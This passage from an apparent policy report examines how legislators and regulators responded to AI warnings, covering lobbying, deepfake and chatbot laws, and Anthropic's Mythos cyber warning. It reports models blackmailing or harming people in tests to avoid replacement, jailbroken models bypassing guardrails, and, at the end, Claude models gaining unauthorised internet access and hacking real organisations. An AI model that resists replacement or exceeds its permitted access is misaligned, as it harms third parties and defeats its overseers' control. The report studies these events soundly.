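Meanwhile, companies were hiring lobbyists. The number of organisations lobbying on AI nearly tripled to 460 in 2023, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counted 2,136 lobbyists on AI issues that year, about four for every member of Congress. Spending on AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). García Martínez quotes a count of 299 federal lobbyists for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI in 2024, though many presumably worked on other subjects too.

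Many of these lobbyists offered to educate busy offices about AI, much as ControlAI did. According to Sludge (2026), academics thought this gave the lobbyists an advantage over impartial policy groups. Companies and their investors also spend more on elections than a small charity can. Leading the Future, a political fund supported by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, had $125 million for the 2026 midterms. Not all of the industry's lobbying opposes regulation, however. Anthropic, whose lobbying also reached a new high in early 2026, had supported California's SB 53.

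Two leading members of the House became more sceptical as the lobbying grew. In 2023, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said he was "freaked out" by the most advanced AI and called for regulation. A year later, as co-chair of the House task force on AI, he wanted to know the specific threat before legislating. The other co-chair, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called licences for frontier models "the wrong path" in April 2024, after months of conversations with IBM and its allies. He thought his colleagues had become more realistic and no longer expected an army of evil robots.

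The timing suggests that lobbying had some influence, but Lieu's question was reasonable, and campaigners needed a good answer to it. According to lgonza and the co-author, Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere to have signed a statement on extinction from AI before ControlAI's campaign. Signing did not commit him to supporting new laws.

Lobbyists and lawmakers told ABC News that the industry's campaign had succeeded, citing the fact that Congress had passed no law regulating AI. That is weak evidence, since Congress passes few laws on anything. Orpheus had concluded in 2023 that Congress usually does nothing.

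### The hearing of June 2025

Members of Congress spoke much more openly about the danger on 25 June 2025, at a House committee hearing on competition with China. The official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), records several exchanges about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all areas.

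Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and said he was working on a bill that would require AGI to be "aligned with human values". Jill Tokuda, another Democrat, asked whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, asked about AI that conducts its own research. A witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, replied that the danger would start when a system could build its own successors, and Moran agreed that this was a critical red line.

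Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* said members of Congress showed an awareness "unthinkable just months ago". But not all members who took the technology seriously wanted to slow it down. Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, wanted the country to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many colleagues, then asked whether too much attention to safety would make America lose the race. Jack Clark of Anthropic described one of the company's models attempting blackmail in a test, but he too thought it was too early to decide whether outside checks should be mandatory.

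ControlAI's American briefings began later that summer, so they can't have prompted the hearing. Recent experiments seem to have had more influence. Krishnamoorthi and the Republican Neal Dunn both asked about tests in which a model had blackmailed or harmed people to avoid replacement. Those tests partly answered Lieu's question about the threat, although Clark stressed that the situations were extreme and artificial.

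### Is awareness what is missing?

The head of the French think tank CeSIA argued in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that the field should now put more effort into meetings like these. According to the essay, AI companies don't follow many existing safety practices and competition discourages them from starting, so governments have to enforce them. Governments don't do so because most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and the essay recommends at least as many advocates as researchers. It also recommends repeated meetings, since one short meeting rarely changes anybody's mind.

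The claim about policymakers is an estimate based largely on meetings held by the author, who acknowledges having a stake in the conclusion. The supporting figures vary in reliability. The essay reports that only one of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI contained the word "takeover". A reader who searched for the idea instead of the word found that 108 submissions, or 7%, discussed loss of control or something close to it. The author accepted this but maintained that fewer than 1% mentioned extinction or a similar catastrophe.

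The essay also counts about 40 members of Congress who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, and estimates that the number doubles about every 5.5 months. Growth at that rate since early 2023 would have multiplied the number more than a hundredfold, so the estimate can apply to only part of the period. Awareness is still limited, since 40 members are about 7% of Congress.

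One objection is that advocates should wait for a warning shot, because safety rules in aviation and nuclear power mostly followed accidents. The author replies that an incident changes policy only if officials already understand what it means and somebody has a measure ready. Sobel's bill supports the point about having a measure ready, since ControlAI had prepared the bill before the September alarm, but it does not show that preparation is enough.

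Other critics doubt the recommended measures would work. Some readers questioned whether existing safety practices would be adequate for future systems, which is a reason to continue the research. The policy analyst Dean Ball worries that acting early could lock in bad rules. The author thinks Ball disagrees mainly because he estimates the danger to be lower, but a government that thinks the danger is high could still choose a harmful rule. Advocacy and research also depend on each other. The author shows policymakers a research paper on AI blackmail in every presentation, and Orpheus needed a draft bill, which someone had to write.

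A former corporate lobbyist commenting on the essay agreed with most of it but questioned its focus on officials' beliefs. The lobbyist argued that American politicians need votes and money, and are hard to persuade if neither the public nor donors want what the advocate wants. Britain's experience fits that objection fairly well. ControlAI persuaded many backbenchers to speak up, but ministers who knew about the warning still had little to lose by refusing a ban.

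## Sexual deepfakes and chatbots' harm to children

AI warnings have most often led to binding laws when the harm was sexual or the victims were children. A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake image or video, made with AI, of a real person naked or in a sexual act. Between May 2025 and December 2026, the United States, Britain and the European Union brought in laws against such images or the tools that make them. Campaigners concerned about chatbots and self-harm also won a law in California.

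### From two schoolgirls to a federal law

In October 2023, Elliston Berry, 14, of Texas and Francesca Mani, 15, of New Jersey each learned that classmates had used AI to make fake nude pictures of them and other girls. According to *Inside the First Major U.S. Bill Tackling AI Harms—and Deepfake Abuse* (Chow, 2025), both girls met silence or indifference when they asked social media platforms and school boards for help. Berry's mother then contacted the office of Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, whose staff drafted the Take It Down Act. The act makes it a crime to publish real or fake intimate images of people without their consent, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim complains.

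| Step | Date | Months since October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate hearing in Texas, where both girls testify | June 2024 | 8 |
| Attempt to pass the bill inside a spending deal fails | December 2024 | 14 |
| Senate passes the bill unanimously | February 2025 | 16 |
| House passes it by 409 votes to 2 | April 2025 | 18 |
| President Trump signs it | May 2025 | 19 |
| Platforms must have a removal process | May 2026 | 31 |

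Hardly anyone in Congress disagreed with the aim, so supporters spent most of the 19 months getting companies' consent and a place on the legislative calendar. The December spending deal collapsed after Elon Musk and Donald Trump urged legislators to reject it. In January, Cruz became chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and his staff persuaded Snapchat and Meta to back the bill. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group, told Chow that companies accepted it largely because it did not change Section 230, the law that protects platforms from civil liability for what users post. The act relies instead on the Federal Trade Commission's existing power to punish unfair business practices.

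Cruz's spokesperson said the biggest challenge with such bills is getting floor time, and credited First Lady Melania Trump with securing it quickly in the House. The First Lady had appeared in Washington with Berry, Mani and other victims in March.

Twelve organisations warned the Senate that the bill could suppress lawful speech, since people might report almost any picture to get it removed. Some Democrats worried instead that the commission had become too weak to enforce the act. Both could be right if platforms remove lawful pictures to be safe while the worst sites ignore the rules.

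Congress also acted later than most states. Almost forty already had some kind of law on online abuse when Trump signed the act, according to Orrick's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law* (2025).

### Grok and the laws that were waiting

In December 2025, Musk announced an image-editing feature for Grok, the chatbot that his company xAI runs on the social network X. Users were soon telling it to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had generated three million sexualised images. On 3 February, 48 signatories cited that figure in a letter to the British technology secretary, published in TheyWorkForYou's *Preventative regulation for AI-generated sexualised imagery* (2026).

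By then many governments had acted. Cyprus Mail's *Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026) lists their responses by region. On 2 January, India gave X 72 hours to report what it was doing. In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January, set a deadline of 9 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. On 14 January, xAI said it had restricted the editing of images, and Malaysia restored access on 23 January. Grok's case went from public alarm to a binding measure and then a product change in about two weeks.

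Britain could move fast partly because it already had a law it could bring into force. In 2025, Parliament had made it a crime to create such images, but the government had set no date for the offence to take effect, according to RUSI's *Grok, Nudification and Addressing Online Harms to Women and Girls*. Some people had accused ministers of delaying (Wiggin, *Non-consensual intimate images*, 2026). On 12 January, technology secretary Liz Kendall promised to bring the offence into force that week (Kendall (2026), in *Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons*). It took effect on 6 February (IAPP, *Pressure on Grok mounts after UK speeds up sexual deepfake ban*).

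Ministers had also been planning to ban nudification tools, which digitally undress people, in a crime bill already before Parliament. On 18 February they announced they would add a requirement that platforms remove intimate images within 48 hours. The bill became law on 29 April.

The European Union also had a suitable bill, though it was meant mainly to simplify the EU's AI Act. The European Commission had proposed it in November 2025, before the scandal. In May 2026, negotiators agreed to include a ban on nudification tools, which Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* connects to Grok. The outcry over Grok produced this ban but did not stop the EU from delaying rules on other harms. The same law postponed obligations on high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later, and one of the two legislators steering it through Parliament said,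 "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" (quoted in the European Parliament's *AI Act*).

The EU's ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). That day, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, according to a German think tank's count reported by Politico and cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Three member states had not yet appointed a regulator.

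Enforcement has been slow in Britain as well. Ofcom opened its investigation a week after first contacting X, but in October it was still deciding whether X had broken the law. By then, it had found that some accounts with no proof of age could see pornography on X, and X had changed its service in response (Ofcom).

Michigan Public (2026) reported that American criticism was far more muted. Cruz wanted the images taken down but said he was "encouraged" by X's promises. The law he sponsored did not yet help much, because platforms had until May to set up their removal process.

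### Chatbots and self-harm

Bereaved parents brought the danger of chatbots to legislators' attention. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its chatbots. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his death. Garcia and Raine's father testified before a Senate subcommittee that September.

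On 13 October 2025, about a year after Garcia's lawsuit, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, a California law on companion chatbots, which are designed to maintain something like a relationship with the user. Operators must have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide, and they must regularly remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is a machine. People injured by a violation can sue. A state senator had introduced the bill in January 2025, before Raine's case, but the case added to the pressure in the last weeks.

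No court had yet decided whether a chatbot was to blame for either death. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risks, partly for lack of empirical analysis. He evidently required less proof for harm to a child whose parents could describe it. SB 243 also had the advantage of requiring fairly little of companies. The day he signed it, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that he feared would keep minors from using such chatbots at all.

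State attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over harms they attributed to ChatGPT, including harm to children. A lawsuit under existing law needs no committee hearing or vote, and a court can bind a company if the state wins. But the case can take years, and the company can contest every claim.

Britain had done less about chatbots than about images. Its Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot that talks only to its user, doesn't search several websites and doesn't generate pornography, as Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) explains. The April crime law only gives ministers the power to close this gap. The government was also consulting on a minimum age for using chatbots.

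### What the news covers

If news coverage determined which warnings governments acted on, the most reported AI risks should have the most laws. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) provides data for a rough check. The researchers collected 31,252 English-language articles on AI from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the AI model GPT-4o to pick out the articles that reported harms, summarize each harm and sort it into one of seven categories. They also checked samples by hand and found good agreement with the model's results. The resulting dataset contained 12,385 articles describing 36,793 harms.

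The table gives the percentage of each country's articles that mentioned four of the categories. An article could mention several.

| Risk | US | UK | Australia | South Africa | India | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality, economy, culture and environment | 37.3 | 36.8 | 34.5 | 44.6 | 28.9 | 25.1 |
| Malicious use | 31.1 | 38.0 | 38.6 | 32.5 | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2 | 21.2 | 20.5 | 24.2 | 15.5 | 25.9 |
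| Misinformation | 19.5 | 18.4 | 21.9 | 18.9 | 16.4 | 15.4 |

News coverage of AI risks matched legislation poorly. American outlets wrote most about AI's effects on the economy, society and the environment, but the first major federal law on harm from AI dealt with fake sexual images. Such images fit most naturally under malicious use, which had a smaller share of coverage in the United States than in any of the other five countries. The category that includes unsafe reliance on chatbots had the smallest share overall, 9.3% of articles, and California legislated on such reliance a year after the sample ended.

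Allaham and colleagues did not set out to predict laws, and their categories are too broad for a firm answer. Their malicious use category combines deepfakes with cyberattacks and disinformation. Their sample ends in the month of Garcia's lawsuit, so it misses most of the reporting on chatbots and suicide. An average over almost three years also hides short bursts of coverage, which may matter, as Walgrave and colleagues' work on Congress suggests. Grok received a very intense burst in January 2026. Still, a large share of steady coverage has not been enough to produce a law.

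The American outlets also disagreed about what the risks were. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 24.9% from left-wing ones. Some right-wing outlets objected that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founders as people of colour, while left-wing outlets reported on algorithms that turned down mortgage applicants of colour. A legislator who proposes a law against biased AI therefore enters an existing political dispute.

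### When an AI issue divides the parties

Four state laws passed between 2019 and 2022 show how such quarrels start. State legislatures introduced nearly 150 AI bills in those years. *How New Issues Become Polarized* searched the National Conference of State Legislatures' database of state bills and found 19 possible cases of enacted AI legislation, only five of which regulated anything. It examined four of them and surveyed legislators in 44 states.

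A 2019 Idaho bill set rules for software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. As first written, it required proof that the software was free of bias. Some legislators denied that there was any racial bias, so the Republican sponsor dropped that requirement and kept one for public access to the software's workings. The bill then passed unanimously. The bail insurance industry had helped draft it, because software that lets more people go home without bail threatens its business.

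In Illinois, by contrast, support for regulating AI in hiring became less bipartisan. In 2019, both parties supported a law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI will assess their video interviews. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment requiring some employers to report applicants' race, although the amendment contained no penalties.

Colorado's 2021 law on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations had opposed it or asked for large changes, and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups had supported it. In 2022 the legislature passed a stronger law, restricting facial recognition in schools and policing, with votes from both parties. Six academics supported that bill, and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from the facial recognition company Clearview AI.

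The study identifies four things that can make an AI issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who speaks for and against it, and which older policy field it becomes part of. The survey of legislators, from late 2021 and early 2022, is consistent with this. In it, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, but 67% of Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. On police use of AI, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

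Only about 2% of the invited legislators replied, so these percentages are rough. Because all four cases are laws that passed, the study cannot show how often partisanship stops a bill. Colorado's insurance law shows that a partisan bill can still pass where one party controls the legislature.

Neither the survey nor the cases covered deepfakes, but the Take It Down Act avoided most of these triggers. Its supporters presented it as protection for children and victims of abuse rather than as a response to discrimination. It used criminal law and removal notices, which Republicans could accept, and its main witnesses were teenagers.

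### A popular bill without a vote

The DEFIANCE Act, a second American bill on sexual deepfakes, would let victims sue the people who make or distribute them. It passed the Senate unanimously in 2024 and again in January 2026. Its backers include Microsoft, Snap and OpenAI, and it has 70 House co-sponsors, 35 from each party, according to UA.News' *Paris Hilton urges US House to pass deepfake bill*. Hilton, a celebrity who says more than 100,000 such fakes of her exist, has campaigned for the bill in person. By her team's count, 83 of the 156 women in Congress have sexual deepfakes of them online. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* reported that the House had still not voted on the bill by November 2026.

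People working on the bill told Politico that Republican leaders did not want to give its Democratic sponsor, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a victory before a possible run for president. IBTimes UK's *Republicans Stall AOC's Paris Hilton-Backed Bill* repeats the claim but notes that the leaders have not confirmed it. House Speaker Mike Johnson had publicly supported the bill earlier in the year.

The DEFIANCE Act makes it harder to attribute the Take It Down Act to sympathy for victims. People tend to respond more strongly to an identifiable person in trouble than to a statistic, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect, and Berry and Mani surely benefited from it. Yet Hilton is at least as identifiable, and in Schiff and Schiff's experiment an email about a wrongly arrested man engaged hardly more legislative offices than a fact sheet did. Berry and Mani had direct contact with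 lawmakers, which a story in an email cannot provide. They spent hours with congressional offices and testified at a hearing, and because Berry's family were also constituents of the senator who took up their case, the issue got onto a powerful legislator's agenda and stayed there.

Having a clear culprit seems mainly to help regulators respond quickly at first. Nudification tools had many obscure makers, and Ofcom had already fined one such site over its age checks, with little political effect. Grok had a famous owner and ran on a platform that regulators already supervised, so they knew whom to contact and wrote within days. But a single large company can also prolong an investigation by answering every question at length, and Ofcom's investigation has continued even after Parliament passed an act.

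Existing law let governments act faster in all three places, through the Federal Trade Commission's powers in America, the Online Safety Act in Britain and the AI Act in Europe. But it did not make them willing to act, and Britain's offence of creating deepfakes went unused for months until embarrassment over Grok led the government to set a date for bringing it into force. There was less existing law to extend to frontier AI, so California had to write new duties in SB 53.

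Congress probably passed the Take It Down Act so easily because it cost industry little and had support in both parties, since a few determined opponents can delay almost anything there. The DEFIANCE Act appears to have both advantages too. The clearest difference is that Take It Down's backers, Cruz and Melania Trump, could get time on the House floor from their own party's leaders. Two bills are too few to be certain that this access explains the different outcomes, and the DEFIANCE Act's right to sue may have quiet opponents. But the explanation fits what Cruz's office said about the difficulty.

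### How long the warnings waited

Campaigners against sexual deepfakes can fairly object that governments ignored them for years. Tools for making such deepfakes became popular in 2017, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), eight years before the federal law. A British woman known as Jodie found fake sexual images of herself online in about 2021, and a close friend was responsible. IBTimes UK's *New UK Law Requires Tech Platforms to Remove Revenge Porn* recounts that the police told her no crime had been committed. Her case had an identifiable victim and culprit, but for years that did little to change the law.

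The 19 months between the schoolgirls' discovery and the president's signature therefore make the response to deepfakes look faster than it was. Measured the same way, from one prominent public warning, the response to frontier AI does not look much slower, since SB 53 became law 28 months after the 2023 statement on extinction. But that law was lighter and covered only one state, and researchers had been warning about extinction long before 2023. Timing one subject from its first warning and the other from its most famous one can make either response look faster.

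Some of the delay was also reasonable. Early tools took more skill to use, and the harm grew quickly once image generators let any teenager make a convincing fake. A proportionate government response would have been smaller in 2018 than in 2024, but it would still have done something for Jodie. Some state legislatures passed early laws, so this was possible.

Governments could survive the delay politically because the harm came one victim at a time. Each new case gave campaigners another chance to be heard, and a law that came eight years late could still protect the next person. Sergey Lagodinsky, who helped design the European ban, said the Commission had earlier lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with the problem.

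## The Mythos warning about cyberattacks in April 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic warned that one of its models could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. The US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met the heads of large American banks about it the same day, whereas victims of sexual deepfakes had waited years for governments to act.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who would use them carelessly or maliciously, and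 said the consequences for economies and national security could be severe.

The company also offered a plan, under which it gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers found them.

### Who reacted, and how soon

| Date | Days after the announcement | Who acted | What they did |
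|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | US Treasury and Federal Reserve | Warned bank chiefs in person |
| 10 April | 3 | Bank of Canada | Met the country's major banks |
| 12 April | 5 | British financial authorities | Were in talks with the national cyber agency, according to press reports |
| 15 April | 8 | British ministers | Wrote an open letter to business leaders |
| 16 April | 9 | House Oversight subcommittee | Held a roundtable on AI |
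| 23 April | 16 | House Homeland Security Committee | Sent staff to classified briefings |
| 13 May | 36 | House Homeland Security Committee | Watched a live demonstration |
| 15 May | 38 | British financial authorities | Published a joint statement |
| 2 June | 56 | President Trump | Signed an executive order |
| 4 June | 58 | House Homeland Security subcommittee | Held a hearing |

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell arranged the bank meeting at short notice, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, later confirmed the meeting on television.

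The same-day response followed earlier discussions between Anthropic and US officials about the model. A week before the announcement, Bessent and Vice-President JD Vance had questioned the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies about AI security, according to The Star's *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). The warning had probably reached Bessent and Vance privately by then, so the response was less sudden than it looks.

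The Express Tribune (2026) reported on 12 April that the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the UK Treasury were in urgent talks with the National Cyber Security Centre. The technology secretary and the security minister published their letter three days later (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, in *AI cyber threats*). The following week, Ofcom passed the warning on to operators of essential services. According to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026), the Bank of England's governor also asked Anthropic to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities, and Anthropic agreed.

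Finance ministries and central banks therefore acted before legislatures. The House Homeland Security subcommittee on cybersecurity held its hearing on frontier models eight weeks after the announcement (Hendrix (2026), in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

### Competition inside one meeting

The House Oversight subcommittee called its roundtable of 16 April "Artificial Intelligence and American Power", a title broad enough for almost any concern about AI. Members raised a great many of them, according to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP:

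- James Walkinshaw worried that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots.
- William Timmons asked whether it should be illegal for AI to make pornographic images of real people.
- John McGuire feared that a model might refuse, on moral grounds, to let US forces take lethal action.
- Yassamin Ansari raised the use of AI in the war with Iran, its energy use and its effect on the climate.
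- Eli Crane asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction".

Many members also brought up Mythos, while Eric Burlison compared one company's automated manufacturing to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

Most of these concerns were reasonable, but different parts of government would have to handle them. Because a roundtable doesn't end in a vote, nobody had to choose among them. The bank chiefs at the Treasury, by contrast, had heard about one danger, and each could order staff to work on it that afternoon. Elsewhere in Congress that day, members were debating surveillance powers, the war with Iran and funding for the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the federal civilian cyber agency, CISA.

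The Mythos warning competed with other AI concerns even in a committee that dealt with cybersecurity. On 23 April, Anthropic and OpenAI gave House Homeland Security staff separate classified briefings on their latest models, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reported on 28 April. The briefings also covered a White House memo accusing China of copying American models. Committee members had also seen a demonstration of how "jailbroken" models, whose safety guardrails users had bypassed, could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Members said the demonstration made regulating AI more urgent to them, and August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called what he had seen "very scary".

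Members of the House Homeland Security Committee got their own demonstration of Mythos on 13 May. The committee's senior Democrat, Bennie Thompson, missed it, and so did its cybersecurity subcommittee chair, Andy Ogles, who had scheduling conflicts, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*. Attendees also discussed how to keep advanced chips from China, according to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026). Trump was meeting China's president that week.

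### Why officials could pass it on quickly

Government bodies were already responsible for dealing with cyberattacks. Bank regulators made banks hold capital against the risk, and Britain had a national agency that published advice and ran a free alert service. An official who received the warning could forward it to people working on the problem, whereas in early 2023 no British ministry had a unit for the risk of extinction.

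Anthropic could also point to flaws its model had found in OpenBSD and other software. The developers had repaired these flaws, so outsiders could examine the repairs. The UK's AI Security Institute had also run its own tests of the model.

Businesses could also start defending themselves at once. Kendall and Jarvis told them to use "the same cyber hygiene measures recommended for traditional cyber threats". They asked boards to discuss the subject at their next meeting, get their companies certified under an existing security scheme and sign up for the alerts. None of these steps required a new law or a scientific advance, and nobody could give companies a comparable list for loss of control.

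Luck and framing probably helped as well. Many of the bank chiefs were already in Washington for an industry meeting. Anthropic presented the danger as a matter of national security and of keeping America's lead in AI, which suited an administration that otherwise had little reason to listen to the company. In February, after a dispute over military uses of Anthropic's models, Trump had said the government would not do business with it again. Because all these advantages were present at once, this case alone cannot show which mattered most.

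Officials also tend to respond to familiar problems with existing measures. A resilience group convened by the Bank of England met on 22 April and declared the financial industry "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). In May, the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury told firms to find and repair flaws faster, but added that they did not intend to introduce new expectations. When asked in Parliament whether it would change its cybersecurity bill, the government promised to keep the matter under review (Westminster Brief). The existing rules may have been adequate, but Kendall and Jarvis had also told businesses that frontier models' abilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight, which is a reason to doubt that the rules would stay adequate for long.

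### A warning that is also an advertisement

Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton University, was unimpressed by the announcement. She told MPs on 14 April that AI companies "cry wolf all the time" (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence* (2026)), and recalled that in 2019 OpenAI had described one of its models as too dangerous to release. Hall accepted that some of the caution was genuine, but she also took the announcement as a sales pitch that customers would have to buy the product to keep up.

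Anthropic did stand to gain commercially. After the May demonstration, a committee aide said it had reinforced the urgency of getting the most advanced American models to federal agencies. That same week, 35 House members asked the National Cyber Director to expand defensive access to such tools, according to MLex's *US House lawmakers urge 'federal-industry' response to AI-charged cyber threats* (2026). By early June, Anthropic planned to release "Mythos-class" models to customers within weeks, according to a letter to Bessent published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The company had said in April that it aimed to do this eventually, once it had better safeguards.

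A company can profit from its own warning even when the warning is true, so officials need evidence from someone with less to gain. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* provided some. In one test, the institute asked models to carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model. It also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

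These results support a narrower claim than Anthropic's. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to a network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Officials then described the same test differently. Kendall and Jarvis called the model "substantially more capable" at attack than its predecessors, while Ofcom called it "incrementally more capable".

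Hall's objection is still a good reason to discount a company's claims, but it is much weaker once a government has done its own testing. She told the same committee she considered the institute the best of its kind in the world. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and a frequent critic of Anthropic, also took this warning seriously. He said people had to ask whether the company was performing its "Chicken Little routine", but judged the danger to be "more on the real side" because a model that writes better code should also be better at finding mistakes in it (Boak and O'Brien (2026), in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*).

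### From Mythos to the August review

The US government changed its policy more than the UK government did. The Trump administration had spent its first year dismantling Biden's AI safety measures, but by early May 2026 it was considering government vetting of new models before their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). On 5 May, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

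Trump signed an executive order on 2 June. He had pulled an earlier version after technology executives had already assembled for the ceremony (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order*, 2026). The two versions were nearly identical, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review in which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order ruled out using the review as a compulsory licence.

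Ten days later, the administration imposed a binding measure. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic shut off two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The department withdrew the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*). The response therefore reached the fourth level for 18 days, but it applied to one company, and the models it took off the market did not include the one in the April warning.

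Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft met officials in Washington on 4 August to go over the draft of the voluntary review. The White House did not plan to publish it (Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Five Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026)).

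Mythos was probably the main reason the White House began considering a review that spring. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* notes that the first reports of the plan named the model as its catalyst. According to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), one source told reporters that a testing framework was already being developed before Mythos. But that framework covered models used by federal, state and local governments, not every powerful new model.

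Without Mythos, the discussion would probably have come a little later. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's abilities by early May, so the White House would soon have faced the same problem from another company. Officials were still working on the framework in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, which gave them another reason to finish it. The warning had less influence on the form of the review than on its timing. National security officials feared a major attack, economic advisers feared delays to new products, and both could accept a voluntary process.

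### The attacks that came in the autumn

In April, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark predicted that other companies would have similar models within a few months. He expected publicly downloadable Chinese models to catch up in 12 to 18 months.

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models, CyberScoop reported that month. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek.

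The rise fits Anthropic's forecast that AI would make attacks more common, but it is weak evidence for the more alarming part of the warning, which described a model that discovered flaws nobody knew about. The British agency described attacks that were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not of a new kind. Criminals using cheap open models did not need Mythos Preview, and withholding it could not have stopped them. Resold access is harder to classify because it could involve any company's models.

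On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to the internet on three occasions and hacked real organisations, according to a letter published by the Office of Representative Casar. Anthropic had failed to contain its own models, which is a separate problem from criminals using cheap ones.

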